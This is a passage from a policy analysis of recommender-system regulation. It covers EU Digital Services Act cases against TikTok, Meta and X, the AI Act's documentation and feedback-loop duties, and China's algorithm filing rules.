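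One official said the tests had not required the exact algorithm. This supports judging a recommender by what it shows people, since nobody could tell from the code and weights alone how repetitive a particular teenager's feed becomes. But the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which means outsiders can't repeat the tests. Facebook and X have defended their own secrecy on similar grounds. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and can challenge the evidence before the Commission decides. A confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

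The Commission had already criticised TikTok's recommender in February 2026 as one of several features it considered addictive. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that those findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). In July, the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

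A case about scam advertisements shows that annual reports can achieve little by themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, states that Meta identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this finding.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It objected to X's paid verification badges, incomplete records of advertisements and barriers to researchers seeking public data. None of these concerned how X ranks posts. X appealed in February 2026, alleging a superficial investigation and serious procedural errors. In July, the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to correct the breaches, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée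 fin 2025* (2026) reports.

The Commission has also investigated X's ranking. In January 2025, it ordered X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender until the end of that year, and later extended the order to the end of 2026. The order should help investigators reconstruct why X changed the ranking in that period. But it can't preserve reasons that nobody wrote down, and those reasons aren't in X's published code either.

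Another dispute concerns which systems a risk report has to cover. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds that X left its chatbot Grok out of three annual reports, although users could use it within X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the DSA covers both. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. If platforms could choose which connected systems to assess, they could also leave out a model whose predictions feed the ranking.

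Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches* notes that the Commission also made preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to public data. TikTok replied that easing its safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law. The concern is reasonable for exposure logs, because a list of every video a person saw can reveal their health or politics. Researchers could work with such logs in a secure facility, but the platform would still have to collect and store them.

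In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The Commission is also collecting comments for an evaluation of the DSA.

### What the AI Act asks, and of whom

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to state in its technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for. The provider must also describe the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and how relevant the system's different parameters are. The documentation must justify the performance metrics and describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

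This is close to a compulsory Reward Report with a changelog, except that it isn't public. The provider must finish the documentation before launch, keep it up to date, and hold it for authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This description fits behaviour feedback well. For example, if a hiring program ranks one group of applicants too low, employers hire few of them, and the program then learns from a record containing few of their successes.

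A program that updates its own parameters while in use clearly continues to learn. Article 15 is harder to apply to repeated retraining, because engineers could describe the result as one system that keeps learning or as a series of new versions. The article also doesn't require an exposure log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify that a ranking system must log each item's position and probability.

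None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU amended the law that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, they now take effect on 2 August 2028.

Most recommenders will remain outside these rules even then. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to classify the recommenders of very large social platforms as high-risk, but the final law does not. The high-risk list does include systems that target job advertisements at particular people and systems intended to influence how people vote. Because the test is the intended purpose, the conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured among X's users would not by itself make X's feed high-risk.

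The list does not include Go programs, Atari programs or video compression, so DeepMind would not have to describe MuZero's reward under Annex IV, either for playing board games or for compressing YouTube's videos. The DSA doesn't cover game-playing programs as such either. It does apply to Roblox as a platform, including how Roblox recommends games to users.

### Algorithm filings in China

China has required filings since March 2022 from companies whose recommenders can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching a service, a company must give the Cyberspace Administration of China details such as the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. It must report any change to these details within ten working days of the change, which is much faster than the DSA's yearly cycle. It must also tell users the recommender's basic principles, purpose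 and main workings. The public sees only part of each filing, and the Weibo example that Mehta and colleagues cite suggests that this part can be too general to reveal anything about a particular algorithm. Even a prompt update to such a filing would not show what the company had changed in the ranking.
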